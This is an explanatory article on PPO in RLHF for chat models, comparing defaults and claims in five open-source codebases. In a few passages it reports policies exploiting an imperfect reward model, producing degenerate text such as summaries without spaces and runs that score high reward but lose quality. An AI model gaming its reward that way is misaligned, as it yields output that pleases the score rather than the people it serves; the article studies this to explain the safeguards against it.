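# Which PPO tricks does chat alignment need? Conflicting defaults and claims in five open RLHF codebases

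## How does PPO train a chat model, and where do the disputed tricks act?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). OpenAI later applied it to language models, using a reward learned from human judgements of their answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, several groups published code for RLHF. Five of these codebases offered PPO for chat models between 2023 and 2024: TRL from Hugging Face, DeepSpeed-Chat from Microsoft, ColossalChat from HPC-AI Tech, NeMo-Aligner from NVIDIA, and the community project OpenRLHF.

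The five codebases all use PPO but differ in details that practitioners often call tricks. They differ on whether to rescale or clip the rewards, and whether to rescale the advantages, which are PPO's estimates of how good each word choice was. They also differ on which weights the critic, a helper model, should start from, and whether the chat model should keep training on ordinary text at the same time. Finally, they differ on where in the computation to apply the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Each choice changes specific numbers at a specific point in a PPO update, so it helps to see one whole update.

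### Three stages, four models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets out the three stages that most later work follows. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to prompts, and a pretrained model trains on those answers with the usual next-token loss to become the SFT model. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.

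The next stage produces a reward model. Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, and a copy of the SFT model, with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss. Adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

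PPO is the last stage of training. The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It answers new prompts (31,000 of them at OpenAI, without human-written answers), and training adjusts its weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, the policy can learn to write bad text that scores well. PPO for chat models therefore also penalizes the policy for drifting away from the SFT model, but this does not always prevent the problem. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, and some of their smallest policies, with 1 billion parameters, ended up writing summaries without spaces between words.

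During this last stage the hardware has to hold four models:

- the policy, which learns;
- the critic, or value model, which also learns, and which predicts at each token the total reward still to come;
- the reward model, which stays frozen;
- the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, against which the code measures the policy's drift.

In *Lecture 4* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that each of the four models takes about 14 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, for a total of 56 gigabytes of weights before any gradients or optimizer states. Developers reduce memory use in different ways. OpenAI used one reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size up to 175 billion, and initialized the critic from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, describes the critic as a small extra output layer on the policy,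 which saves nearly all the memory a separate critic would need. GRPO, a relative of PPO that is popular for training reasoning models, has no critic.

### From a response to per-token rewards

An update begins with a batch of prompts. The policy samples a response to each, token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ has $T$ tokens, and the last is normally a special marker that ends the text. In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, and the state $s_t$ in which the policy chooses $y_t$ consists of the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$.

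The reward model then reads the finished response and returns the one score $R(x,y)$. Meanwhile the code runs the reference model over the same text and compares, at each token, the log-probabilities under the two models:

$$k_t = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the time it sampled the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The average of $k_t$ over the tokens that the policy might sample in a given state is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This average is never negative, but a single $k_t$ is negative whenever the reference model gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does.

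The score and the log-ratios combine into one reward per token:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta k_t & \text{for } t < T \\ R(x,y) - \beta k_T & \text{for } t = T \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. InstructGPT used 0.02, and Huang and colleagues used 0.05. *Back to Basics* (2024), which argues for simpler alternatives to PPO, points out that only the end marker gets a score from the reward model in this scheme. Every other token has just its KL term, so most of the rewards in the sequence are small. Huang and colleagues give a real example in which the last token has a score of 4.50 and the remaining entries are KL penalties.

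### From rewards to advantages

One score at the very end is a poor guide to which of several hundred tokens deserved it, and this is what the critic is for. For every state it predicts $V(s_t)$, the total reward from token $t$ onward, KL penalties included. The code compares successive predictions in the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_{T+1}) = 0.$$

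If $\delta_t$ is positive, the reward for token $t$ plus the critic's prediction after it is higher than the critic's prediction before it. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 would make later rewards count for less. Almost every RLHF implementation sets $\gamma$ to 1 because the score applies to the whole answer, so there is no reason to shrink it for the early tokens, as Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*.

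The TD error already estimates the advantage of a token, that is, how much better the token turned out than the critic predicted. But it trusts the critic for everything after the next step, and if the critic is wrong, the estimate is biased. One could instead add up all the rewards that actually followed and subtract $V(s_t)$. That estimate does not depend on the critic being accurate, but it is noisy, because it also picks up the luck of every later token. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out for simulated robots, mixes the two:

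$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}.$$

$\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, $l$ counts the steps ahead, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the current token's TD error remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the sum of actual rewards minus $V(s_t)$. A common value is 0.95. At that value, the last token's TD error, which includes the score, has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent, in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. In a long answer, the score therefore affects the advantages of early tokens almost entirely through the critic.

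### A four-token example

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the policy answers "It is Paris", followed by the end marker. The numbers are invented. The reward model gives a score of 2.0, and the settings are $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. This $\lambda$ is lower than in practice, to keep the arithmetic short.

| $t$ | Token | Log-ratio $k_t$ | Reward $r_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | TD error $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
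|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | is | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| 3 | Paris | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | end marker | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

We first compute each token's reward. "It" has a log-ratio of 1, meaning the policy gave it about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model did, so it receives a penalty of 0.1. "Paris" has a negative log-ratio and receives a small bonus. The end marker receives the score minus its penalty, $2.0 - 0.1 \times 2.0 = 1.8$.

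The next step is to compute the TD errors. For "is", the reward is zero and the critic's prediction falls from 1.6 before the token to 0.7 after it, so $\delta_2 = 0 + 0.7 - 1.6 = -0.9$. Nothing follows the end marker, so $\delta_4 = 1.8 - 1.4 = 0.4$.

GAE computes advantages backward from the last token, whose advantage equals its TD error, 0.4. Then $\hat A_3 = 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.0$, $\hat A_2 = -0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = -0.4$, and $\hat A_1 = 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.2$. The update will make "Paris" more likely and "is" less likely, even though both belong to the same well-scored answer.

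With $\lambda = 0.95$, the same rewards and critic values give advantages of about 0.61, 0.22, 1.18 and 0.40. The advantage for "is" changes from negative to positive because the token now gets more credit for the good ending, enough to outweigh the drop in the critic's value.

### The two losses

With the advantages fixed, the code starts to change weights. It usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch, since sampling responses is expensive, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO tracks the difference with the ratio

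$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights $\theta$. This ratio is easy to confuse with the one inside $k_t$. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which normally stays the same for the whole of training. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the policy with its own state at the start of the batch, and for that the code needs only stored log-probabilities, so there is no fifth model in memory.

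The clipped policy loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\!\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big),$$

where clip forces $\rho_t$ into the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take "Paris", with its advantage of 1.0, and suppose that a few steps have raised $\rho_3$ to 1.3. The unclipped product is 1.3, the clipped one 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. That value no longer depends on the weights, so this token stops pushing. Now suppose the same steps have also raised $\rho_2$ to 1.3, which is the wrong direction for "is" with its advantage of −0.4. The products are −0.52 and −0.48, the minimum is the unclipped −0.52, and the gradient keeps working to bring the probability down. Clipping thus switches off a token only when the policy has already moved far enough the right way. On the very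 first step all ratios are 1 and it does nothing. An implementation that takes a single step per batch never clips.

The critic trains alongside. Its target for each state is the advantage plus the prediction it made when the policy sampled the response, $\hat G_t = \hat A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, which in the example gives 1.3, 1.2, 1.7 and 1.8. The value loss is the squared error

$$L_{\text{value}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat G_t\big)^2,$$

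with $\phi$ for the critic's current weights. Many implementations clip this loss too, so that the critic cannot move far from its earlier predictions in one update. The total is $L_{\text{policy}} + c_V L_{\text{value}}$ for some coefficient $c_V$. After the last step on the batch, the current policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the cycle starts again with new prompts.

### Where the five choices enter

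| Disputed choice | Point of entry | Numbers it touches in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalization and clipping | between the reward model and the per-token rewards | the score of 2.0 |
| Placement of the KL penalty | either in the per-token rewards or in the loss | the terms −0.1, 0, 0.1 and −0.2 inside $r_t$ |
| Critic initialization | before the first update | the critic's 1.1, 1.6, 0.7 and 1.4 |
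| Advantage whitening | between GAE and the policy loss | the advantages 0.2, −0.4, 1.0 and 0.4 |
| Pretraining-loss mixing | in the total loss | none; it adds a term computed on other text |

Reward normalization subtracts a mean from the score and divides by a standard deviation, and reward clipping limits the score to a fixed range. Reward whitening comes slightly later and rescales the whole sequence $r_t$, including the KL terms. Advantage whitening shifts and scales the advantages across a batch to mean zero and standard deviation one. Pretraining-loss mixing, which OpenAI called PPO-ptx, adds the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text.

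A change early in the computation affects all the later steps. A different score changes $\delta_4$, which changes all four advantages and the critic's targets. The code usually whitens the advantages after computing the critic's targets, so whitening changes only the policy's update.

### Defaults and ablations

A default is the value a codebase uses when the user sets none. The example scripts that ship with a codebase often set their own values, so a library's tutorial run can whiten advantages even if the library doesn't do so by default. A default also doesn't show whether the developers tried anything else. Even settings that nobody argues about vary. For example, Huang and colleagues weight the value loss by $c_V = 0.1$, while Lambert's lecture gives 0.5 to 1.0 as the typical range.

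Showing that a trick matters requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. In the original PPO paper, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues ran one on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They compared clipping, a KL penalty toward the old policy, and neither. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Clipping averaged 0.82 at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74.

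*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also searched over settings for each variant. Clipping at $\epsilon = 0.3$ scored only 0.70, so anyone who had tried that value alone would have concluded that the penalty was better. An ablation that switches off a trick but leaves the learning rate and $\beta$ unchanged may measure how well the old settings suit the new variant. Its results also apply first to the conditions tested, and the policies in this paper were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, far smaller than a chat model.

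Testing tricks this carefully on language models takes a lot of compute. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), a paper on an alternative to PPO, reports about five hours on four A100 GPUs for each training run, and no budget for large sweeps or many repeats. But repeats are needed, because runs that differ only in random seed can end very differently. Huang and colleagues trained every model size with four seeds, and two of their 1-billion-parameter runs drifted so far from the SFT model that GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. With only one run per setting, a researcher could easily have blamed such a collapse on the trick under test. Those two runs also had higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, so an ablation that reports only reward can rank the variants in the wrong order. Outside judges can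 mislead too, since they often favor longer answers, and a trick that only changes the length of the output can appear to change its quality.

The five choices also interact. If every per-token reward and critic value in the four-token example doubles, all four advantages double. Whitening then removes the factor of two from the advantages, but the value loss still quadruples. Ablations of reward scaling may therefore correctly find little effect on the policy in a codebase that whitens advantages and a large effect in one that does not. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varies preference data, algorithm, reward model and prompts one at a time, which measures each component's effect with the rest of the setup fixed. Testing whether one trick makes another redundant requires running the combinations.

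## Where did the tricks come from?

Most of the tricks in the open codebases go back to OpenAI, which published three projects on PPO for language models between 2019 and 2022. The recipe changed each time, so two developers could both follow OpenAI and still set different defaults.

### Three OpenAI recipes

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles or Reddit posts. They rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting model. They used the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines, a library built for games and simulated robots, and kept most of its default settings.

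In the style tasks they did not fix the KL coefficient $\beta$. They chose a target for the KL divergence from the starting model and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach it:

$$e = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e).$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and the policy has drifted to 9. The relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and so $\beta$ rises by 2 percent. Ziegler and colleagues wanted this controller because runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end up at different distances from the starting model, making them hard to compare. They did not argue that it produced better text, and they used a fixed $\beta$ for summarization.

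A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) changed much of this. The team trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts. They shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, but did not rescale them. The critic, previously an output layer on the policy, became a separate network initialized from the reward model's weights. InstructGPT kept this design in 2022 and added the pretraining mix.

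| Choice | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward normalization | mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses | shift only: human-written summaries average 0 | shift only: labelers' answers average 0 |
| Whitening | rewards and advantages, in the code only | not stated | not stated |
| Critic | output layer on the policy | separate network, same size as the policy | separate network, 6 billion parameters for every policy |
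| Critic's starting weights | output layer at zero | reward model | reward model |
| KL coefficient | adaptive for style; fixed at 0.1 (news) and 0.03 (Reddit) | fixed at 0.05 | fixed at 0.02 |
| Pretraining mix | none | none | coefficient 27.8 |
| Responses sampled in training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The values of $\beta$ are hard to compare across the columns, because the strength of a penalty depends on how widely the scores spread. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 makes the penalty for 10 nats of drift equal to one standard deviation. If their standard deviation is 4, the same penalty is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The 2019 recipe fixes the spread, while the later two only shift the average. So a developer who copies InstructGPT's 0.02 but uses a different reward model may get a much stronger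 or weaker penalty than OpenAI had.

OpenAI tested only some of these choices. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty in an experiment where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, the policy wrote ungrammatical strings of repeated words. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, did not fix this. Stiennon and colleagues got clearly higher reward with a separate critic than with one that shared the policy's network. They attribute this to the critic's updates, which can partly destroy a shared network's pretrained abilities early in training. But they did not compare different starting weights for the separate critic, so this result does not show whether it should start from the reward model.

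For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran experiments on the pretraining mix and the size of $\beta$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also gives a practical reason for using a small critic with a large policy. Training reward models with 175 billion parameters was less stable, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the critic. None of the three papers reports an ablation of reward normalization, whitening or the critic's starting weights. In all three projects, OpenAI subtracted the KL penalty from the reward and didn't compare this with applying it elsewhere.

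Open libraries copied parts of these recipes anyway, including the KL controller. PyTorch's documentation credits the 2019 code as the source of its version. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, TRL still had a KL controller in version 0.11.4 but later deleted it, and developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed $\beta$, or dropped the KL term in many recipes for reasoning models.

### Ablations on simulated robots

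While OpenAI was working on summaries, two groups studied how much such details matter in PPO's original setting. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO, which explicitly constrains each update's KL divergence from the previous policy. They found nine additions in the OpenAI Baselines PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, including scaling the rewards, clipping the rewards, clipping the value loss and lowering the learning rate over time.

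Limited compute restricted the full ablation to four additions, which gives 16 combinations. Each combination had its own search for the best learning rate, with five agents trained per setting on two simulated walking tasks. Reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and a special initialization of the networks were each necessary for the best scores, but clipping the value loss was not. The ablation did not include reward clipping.

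Engstrom and colleagues then trained both algorithms with and without the additions, using at least 80 agents for each average score:

| Variant | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the additions improved PPO's score by 17 percent and TRPO's by 21 percent, while switching from TRPO to PPO improved the score by at most 5 percent. PPO's clipped policy loss, supposedly its main innovation, also seemed to matter less than the additions. A version without clipping but with a tuned set of additions beat the clipped version without additions on all three tasks.

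In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) covered far more choices. They implemented over 50 in one program and trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Because choices interact, the researchers grouped related ones and sampled random combinations within each group. For each value of a choice, they took the 95th percentile of scores, which approximates how well that value does after some tuning of the other choices.

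Some of their findings concern the disputed tricks. Whitening the advantages in each minibatch made little difference. Separate networks for policy and critic did better than a shared one on four of the five robots. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two robots, helped slightly on two, and significantly hurt performance on the fifth. Clipping the value loss hurt performance at every threshold they tried. KL penalties helped noticeably on only one robot.

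### Why chat models may behave differently

The finding about KL penalties clearly doesn't carry over, since without a penalty the policy of Ziegler and colleagues stopped writing sentences. A simulator computes the reward exactly, so a policy trained in one has no imperfect reward model to exploit. The penalties that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested also had a different purpose. They pulled the policy toward its own recent behavior or toward a fixed random distribution, and there was no pretrained model to preserve.

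The rewards also differ, since a simulated robot gets one at each of up to 1,000 steps, while a chat model gets one score at the end of its response, plus the small KL terms. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a bandit problem, meaning one decision followed by one payoff. With so little feedback per response, the critic's starting point could matter more than it does for a robot. Neither robot study could test a critic that starts from a reward model, because a simulator has no reward model.

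The robot policies also began with random weights, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the choice of those weights mattered a great deal. Making the last layer's initial weights smaller raised the Humanoid score by 66 percent. This advice is of little use for a chat model, which starts from an SFT model that already writes fluent answers. But because the chat model starts with much more ability that a bad update can damage, a shared critic could do more harm there than in a robot policy.

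Chat training can also be short. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 256,000 responses, sampled in 500 rounds of 512, and made one pass over each batch. Engstrom and colleagues made ten. With more passes, clipping takes effect more often and the stored advantages become more out of date, so a trick that controls these effects may make little difference in a single pass. Still, the general warning from both studies, that small code details can matter more than the choice of algorithm, could well hold for language models.

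### The 2023 reproduction

OpenAI released the code for its 2019 project as lm-human-preferences, but for years few people could run it because it needed an outdated version of TensorFlow and eight V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes each. Huang and colleagues rebuilt it in their 2023 post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, written before their work on Reddit summaries. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so they ran the old code and their own on similar replacement data. The learning curves were nearly identical on the style tasks.

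The match required many details that the 2019 paper does not mention. The weights of the critic's output layer all start at zero, so it initially predicts zero for every token. The code clips the value loss, a practice inherited from OpenAI Baselines. It also divides the policy's logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities) by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. In an informal test without this division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The post gives a KL target of 6 for both style tasks, but the paper gives 10 for cheerful text.

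Another omission was whitening, which the code applies to both the per-token rewards and the advantages. It adds the original mean back only for the rewards.

Adding the mean back can change rewards that were zero. In the four-token example, treated as a whole batch, the rewards −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1.8 become about −0.25, −0.12, 0.00 and 2.17, so the word "is" goes from a reward of zero to a small penalty. This was probably harmless in the 2019 code, which sampled a fixed number of tokens (24 in the style tasks) and continued even after an end marker. Every response therefore received the same number of these shifts. If responses vary in length, longer ones receive more shifts, and the same code can start to influence how long the answers are.

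The most surprising detail was in Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, which keeps the step from becoming huge when gradients are tiny. TensorFlow and PyTorch place $\varepsilon$ differently in the formula. In PyTorch, its effective value at step $t$ is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, where $\beta_2$ is an Adam setting unrelated to the KL coefficient. At the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this is about 3 percent of $\varepsilon$ on the first step, so PyTorch makes larger changes early in training even with identical settings.

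Huang and colleagues measured the effect over the first two epochs on the same recorded responses and rewards:

| Measurement | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios outside the clipping range | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

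With the smallest GPT-2 model, both versions of Adam reached similar performance. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run. So a developer who translated OpenAI's code into PyTorch line by line and copied every setting could still get less stable training, and might then add a trick to fix it.

Huang and colleagues did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results, because a run took almost four days and training was brittle. In the run they tried, the reward went up, but the policy did not learn to copy whole sentences from the source as OpenAI's had. Matching a learning curve shows that a set of details is sufficient, but not which of them are necessary. The post compares versions with and without a detail only for Adam and, informally, for the temperature, but not for reward normalization, either kind of whitening or the critic's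 zero start.

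## What did the five codebases ship and claim?

All five codebases draw on OpenAI's work, but on different parts of it. The table shows each codebase's defaults for the five disputed choices. Values marked "example" come from a launch script instead. An unknown value does not mean the feature is missing.

| Codebase and version | Reward normalization and clipping | Advantage whitening | Critic's starting weights | Pretraining loss | KL penalty |
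|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, old trainer (0.11.0) | both optional, both off | always on | output layer on the policy, random weights | none | in the reward; adaptive, starting at 0.2 |
| TRL, replacement (July 2026) | no option for either | no option; unknown whether on | separate model, which the user supplies | no option | in the reward; fixed at 0.05 |
| DeepSpeed-Chat (2023) | unknown | unknown | reward model | optional; coefficient unknown | unknown |
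| ColossalChat (2023 code and 2024 rewrite) | unknown | unknown | separate model; weights unknown | unknown | unknown |
| OpenRLHF (2024) | normalization optional, off; on in the example | yes, with statistics from all GPUs | reward model | on the list of tricks; coefficient unknown | in the reward; 0.01 in the example |
| OpenRLHF (0.10.2, July 2026) | normalization optional, off; clipping range adjustable | on; the user can skip the division by the standard deviation | separate model; the user can name the weights | removed | in the reward, or in the loss with a flag; default coefficient unknown |
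| NeMo-Aligner (2024) | unknown | unknown | reward model, as advice to the user | unknown | unknown |

TRL's old trainer and OpenRLHF's example run PPO with very different settings. TRL's KL coefficient starts 20 times as large as OpenRLHF's. Its critic is a single output layer with random weights, while OpenRLHF's is a whole network already trained to score answers.

### TRL's two trainers

TRL has had two PPO trainer classes, both named `PPOTrainer`. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation page for version 0.11.0, lists the old one's defaults. The default policy is GPT-2 and the default reward comes from a classifier that detects positive film reviews, so Hugging Face probably chose these settings for small demonstrations, not chat models.

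Hugging Face credits OpenAI's 2020 summarization project as the main inspiration for TRL, but on two of the disputed choices TRL's defaults are closer to the 2019 project. As in 2019, the critic is an output layer on the policy, and the KL coefficient adapts to keep the KL near a target, here 6 nats. Unlike the 2019 code, TRL starts the critic's output layer with random weights instead of zeros, so the critic's first predictions are noise.

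The KL controller reacts slowly with these defaults. After each batch it multiplies $\beta$ by

$$1 + e\,\frac{n}{10{,}000},$$

where $e$ is the relative error from the 2019 formula, clipped to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and $n$ is the number of responses in the batch. With the default 128 responses, $\beta$ can change by at most 0.26 percent per batch, and it would need about 270 batches to double. The code counts responses across all GPUs, so eight GPUs with 128 responses each raise the limit to 2 percent. Two users with identical settings can therefore train with different KL penalties because one of them has more hardware.

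The old trainer's source code on Hugging Face contains details that the list of options leaves out. With score scaling on, the code keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores and divides each new score by the standard deviation. Another option, score normalization, also subtracts the mean, but it has no effect unless scaling is on. With a running mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 2.0 becomes 1.0 with scaling alone and 0.5 with both. The same answer can get a different reward later in the run because the mean and standard deviation keep changing, unlike in OpenAI's 2019 recipe.

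Clipping comes after scaling, so a clipping value of 3 means three standard deviations if scaling is on and three raw points if it is off.

TRL's old trainer also has an option to whiten the per-token rewards, again off by default. It always whitens the advantages, so anyone who wants to test this trick has to edit the code. It has no pretraining loss.

For the replacement, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page of July 2026 names *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* as the basis. The two trainers differ in several settings at once:

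| Setting | Old trainer (0.11.0) | Replacement (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $1.41\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| KL coefficient | starts at 0.2, adaptive | 0.05, fixed |
| Formulas for the KL term | four | two |
| Critic | output layer on the policy | separate model |
| Score scaling, normalization and clipping | optional, off | no options |
| Reward whitening | optional, off | optional, off |
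| Penalty for a missing end marker | no option | optional, off |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| $\lambda$ in GAE | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The smaller KL coefficient lets the policy drift further, while the smaller learning rate slows the drift. If text quality changes after a user upgrades TRL, the separate critic is only one of several possible causes.

The new trainer takes the critic as an argument, so a user can pass a copy of the reward model or a copy of the SFT model with a fresh output layer. The KL term still defaults to the plain log-ratio $k_t$. The alternative, which Hugging Face calls k3, has the same average but is never negative for any token.

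### The other four codebases

Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft designed *DeepSpeed-Chat* to copy InstructGPT, and they claim a "one-to-one correspondence" with its three training stages. Their code takes one path for the policy's weights and one for the critic's, but none for a separate reward model. In a typical launch command, the critic's path is set to the output of the reward-model stage, so the critic and the reward model start from the same weights.

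The critic is also small. The DeepSpeed-Chat examples pair policies of 1.3, 13 and 66 billion parameters, from Meta's OPT family, with a reward model and critic of only 350 million each. The largest policy has about 190 times as many parameters as the critic, whereas the largest ratio in InstructGPT was about 29.

DeepSpeed-Chat's PPO stage offers two optional features, the pretraining mix from InstructGPT, which it calls mixture training, and an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. For the EMA, the code keeps a second copy of the policy and moves it a small step toward the current weights after each update. The user can then evaluate or release this averaged copy instead of the final weights. Yao and colleagues note that both features require extra memory and training time.

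OpenRLHF's developers were more explicit about tricks. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, list eleven that they use to stabilize PPO. Five concern the disputed choices:

- reward normalization;
- advantage normalization, with the mean and standard deviation computed over all GPUs;
- a critic that starts from the reward model;
- a pretraining loss, with its weight tuned relative to the size of the policy loss;
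- a KL penalty against the SFT model.

The remaining six include GAE, a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy, and an initial period when only the critic trains. The paper's equation subtracts the KL penalty from the reward model's score, as OpenAI did. The list calls the penalty a "loss term", which could wrongly suggest that it is separate from the reward.

A user also can't learn the defaults from the list. Hu and colleagues give an example launch command for training a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 A100 GPUs, and it includes a flag that turns on reward normalization. Although normalization is on the list of recommended tricks, a user who writes a new command without that flag trains on unnormalized rewards.

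The same command sets $\beta$ to 0.01, a tenth of what OpenAI used for news summaries in 2019, also on normalized scores.

NVIDIA's guide to NeMo-Aligner advises users to initialize the critic from the trained reward model's checkpoint. Hu and colleagues report that ColossalChat's critic is separate from the policy, but they don't name the version they looked at.

### The developers' claims about one another

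The 2024 OpenRLHF paper compares four codebases in a table of features, one of which is "PPO Implementation Tricks". OpenRLHF and TRL get a check mark, and DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat get a cross. An older README file for OpenRLHF has the same feature in its comparison, and also mentions bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat's engine. Hu and colleagues do not define how many tricks a codebase needs for a check mark, but their own list offers a way to test the claim:

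| Trick on OpenRLHF's list | TRL, old trainer | DeepSpeed-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward normalization | optional, off | unknown |
| Advantage normalization | always on | unknown |
| Critic starts from the reward model | no | yes |
| Pretraining loss | no | optional |
| Critic has a higher learning rate | no, one rate for both by default | no in a typical launch command |
| Only the critic trains at first | no option | unknown |
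| GAE | yes | unknown |

TRL got a check mark although it lacks two of the five disputed tricks, and DeepSpeed-Chat got a cross although it has exactly those two. The check mark for TRL makes sense if Hu and colleagues were thinking mainly of reward and advantage normalization, but the cross for DeepSpeed-Chat would be wrong if it meant that the codebase has no tricks. We can't tell whether the cross for ColossalChat is fair, since most of its cells are unknown.

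Two codebases differ on whether the policy or the critic gets the higher learning rate. Hu and colleagues trained the policy at $5\times10^{-7}$ and the critic at $9\times10^{-6}$, a rate 18 times as high. A typical DeepSpeed-Chat command from June 2023 uses $9.65\times10^{-6}$ for the policy, about twice the critic's $5\times10^{-6}$.

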